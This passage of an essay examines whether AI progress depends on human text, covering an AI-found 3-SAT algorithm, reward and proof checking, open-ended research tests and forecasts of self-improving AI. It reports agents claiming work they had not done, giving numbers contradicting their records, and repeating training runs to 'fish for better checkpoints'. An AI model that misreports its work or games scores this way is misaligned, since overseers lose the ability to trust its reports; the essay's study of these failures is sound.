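The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't have this problem. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a solver has to set *n* switches on or off so as to satisfy a list of conditions, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 5 is on". Trying every setting takes up to 2 to the power *n* attempts. The hypothesis, as Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, explains, was that the worst cases always take exponential time. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gives a method that does better:

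```
Hypothesis       steps ≥ 2^(c × n), for some fixed c above 0
New algorithm    steps = 2^e, where e ÷ n shrinks towards 0 as n grows
```

If *e* were the square root of *n*, for example, 10,000 switches would take 2 to the power 100 steps instead of 2 to the power 10,000. (The real exponent grows differently.)

An internal version of Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens without human input. Researchers later helped it improve the presentation. OpenAI announced a similar result the same month, which Anthropic describes as independent. Because the two companies' systems reached similar results at almost the same time, the ideas they needed may already have been in the published literature that both had learned from.

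Anthropic's paper cites 92 earlier works, on subjects ranging from the complexity of counting problems to the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. The list doesn't show which works the model used to find the algorithm, but it fits Levine's description of a system that copies human methods. Still, a model that had only learned to repeat or paraphrase its training text could not have found this algorithm.

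### What reward and machine checking added

Human text alone doesn't explain language models' abilities. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024, and won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Models were already learning from enormous amounts of human text in 2023. Developers have since added far more training by reward, but they have also used more computing power, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from reward.

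Reinforcement learning, in turn, works only if the model sometimes succeeds. An untrained network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a chance of about 1 in 10^100 of writing any particular 20-token answer, so it would almost certainly never earn a reward by guessing. AlphaZero could learn from scratch because nearly every finished game of Go has a winner, even when both players move at random. Random tokens almost never form a proof, so a language model needs pretraining to make its first successes common enough to reinforce.

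Karpathy thinks most of the information that shapes a language model still comes from imitating human text, with everything else "bolted on". But the amount of information is a poor measure of its importance. A pass or fail grade on a 50-page proof carries at most 1 bit, less than the model gets from many single words of text. Training on such grades can still teach the model to check its steps instead of writing something that only sounds like a proof.

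Checking also makes it possible to profit from a huge number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A system that is right once in 1,000 attempts has a 99.3% chance of at least one success in 5,000. But the extra attempts help only if something can pick out a correct one. A checker that accepts every correct attempt may not be enough, because it may also accept wrong ones.

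| Wrong attempts that the checker accepts | Accepted attempts that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% |

With the same numbers in training, a checker that accepts 1 in 100 wrong attempts gives about ten of every eleven rewards to mistakes, so the model learns to make mistakes that the checker misses.

Mathematics has an unusually good checker in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. Lean seems to have helped more to confirm these proofs than to find them, since OpenAI's agents had their Navier–Stokes proof before GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean. Even without Lean, a model can check a proof line by line for gaps, which it can't do with a business plan. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the system, so we can only guess how much practice with automatic checking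 contributed.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means, or whether it is useful. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the meaning of OpenAI's Lean statement and found it correct, though its bound is slightly weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper. Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The exponential time hypothesis is still false, because it concerns how running time grows as inputs get arbitrarily large, but the result won't help anyone solve real scheduling problems faster.

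### Where answers are hard to check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This gap is the most important limit on what the proofs show, because much of what people call general intelligence consists of deciding which question to ask, what evidence would settle it and when to give up on an idea.

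Their main evidence is an experiment that Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

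The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas close to the authors' own but rejected them after testing them on tiny or artificial datasets. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

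Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had their own preferred approach to the question, knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and got similar results. In a larger test in other sciences, described in *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine agents each write 15 follow-up papers on research directions supplied by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

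However, the line between checkable and open-ended tasks isn't sharp. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) set a task with a numerical target. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. After an adjustment for speed, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that technique's gains, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved nothing useful.

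Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Scores vary by chance between runs, and if they are normally distributed, the best of ten runs of a worthless method can be expected to score about 1.5 standard deviations above that method's average. A score is a much weaker check than Lean because a system can raise it without improving anything. Newer models that had probably learned about the original technique in training also failed to match it, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only difficulty.

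Other results don't fit a simple division either. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs trained models. Programs are easier to test than research ideas, so verifiability alone can't explain that failure. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, a long and messy job. The agent needed help once, after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials.

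These studies are good evidence that the gap exists, but they don't show that it is growing. Showing growth would require repeated measurements of both kinds of task, and Kapoor and colleagues are only now planning to repeat theirs regularly. Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse on their test. Companies have also released stronger models since most of these experiments.

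### Learning chiefly from experience

These agents carry on with plans that aren't working and don't get better at research as they do it. If Sutton is right, we should expect these weaknesses in systems that began by imitating text. Patel is now much more optimistic about AI but still accepts part of this diagnosis, saying in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at ordinary work.

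It is much less clear how to fix the problem than what the problem is. ARC-AGI-3 should suit systems that learn from experience, yet language models with fixed weights have the best scores on it. Even if these models had practised on similar games, the results show that a system trained first on text can then learn something new by acting, at least in small worlds with clear goals.

Outside games, the wordless system closest to this route may be V-JEPA 2, the video-trained network that can control a robot arm. But it doesn't learn from whether its own attempts succeed, so it is only a partial example of what Sutton has in mind.

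Vakde hopes that someone will find a general method like AlphaZero's, and thinks that Sutton, the former DeepMind researcher David Silver and the programmer John Carmack are working on something like it. The claim that such a system will overtake language models at general reasoning is still a forecast, supported by AlphaZero's success at games and the fact that animals learn this way, with evolution's help.

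### A small core with little stored knowledge

Karpathy's "cognitive core" would keep a language model's procedures for solving problems but few of its facts. It could look up the date of a treaty, for example, instead of relying on memory.

Some comparisons of existing models give this idea some support. Qwen3.8-27B scores within 7 percentage points of Kimi K3 on ARC-AGI-1, although Kimi K3 has about 100 times as many parameters. On ARC-AGI-2, however, Qwen3.8-27B is 18 points behind. Both models also contain many facts, so neither is a cognitive core.

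It may also be hard to say which facts to remove. Working out why a boat floats lower after taking on cargo uses facts about weight and water, and predicting that a colleague will be offended uses facts about people. A core without these facts might reason well only about symbols. Even if the facts could be removed, Karpathy's core would have learned its procedures from text, so it would not show that text is unnecessary.

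Vakde instead thinks the general part of an AI system is its training algorithm, and that the trained weights are just what the algorithm produces for a particular collection of tasks. Companies train a language model on almost everything and then freeze it. For a narrower purpose, Vakde suggests training a network from scratch on a small set of examples that covers the task, and letting it keep learning while in use.

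Results from small networks give some support to training from scratch without human text. TRM's method works on ARC, Sudoku and mazes, though a separate network has to be trained for each. But all of these puzzles have definite answers and fit on a grid, and people prepared the training examples. Vakde thinks the approach might extend to ARC-AGI-3, but only with significant changes and a much larger network. Vakde also expects that training from scratch can beat today's best language models, but says this is unproven.

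The main difficulty is finding examples that cover the task. A thousand good puzzles can show every concept that ARC uses, but no one could choose a thousand examples that cover the work of a solicitor or a nurse. Vakde answers that such broad tasks would require an enormous collection of examples, and that a network trained on it would be close to a language model. This is reasonable, but it removes much of the contrast between the two routes. A general training algorithm still needs data about nearly everything, and text is the main place where people have collected it.

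Training language models by reward may produce a simple core of general intelligence that nobody designed. A chain of thought can combine small procedures that the model learned from text, and training reinforces the combinations that work. Evolution also worked by trial and error, and it produced a recipe for the human brain small enough to fit in the genome. Byrnes is sceptical because people designed every large-scale learning algorithm so far, from the early perceptron to the transformer, through experiment and thought, while automatic search has at most adjusted a few settings. Byrnes is more open to the possibility that language models will do the research needed to design such algorithms themselves.

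### How observers read the same evidence

Patel's change of mind depends on that possibility. Earlier in 2026, Patel would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models already do well. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies need it less than mathematicians do, because a company mainly wants to know whether a new training method works, while a mathematician wants to understand why something is true. Patel also cites the evaluator METR, which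 found that Anthropic was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as in the previous year, probably in large part because of its own use of AI.

Owen and Bye tested something close to this argument by asking models for a training method that works, and the models did badly. Patel could answer that those models are already out of date. That may be true, but the prediction would then depend on abilities that the public tests haven't yet shown.

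In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, puts the chance of such an explosion at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI automates its own research, it will soon fix weaknesses such as needing so many examples. In that case, text would have been essential for building the first capable AI researchers but not for the systems they go on to invent. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify much confidence in such a rapid feedback loop. The proofs of autumn 2026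 don't settle this, because a system can check a proof by thinking but has to use computing power to find out whether a training method works.

Erdil also made two shorter-term predictions: that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots well enough to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed. If systems that began with text can do both, Sutton's claim that text is the wrong place to start will be much harder to defend.
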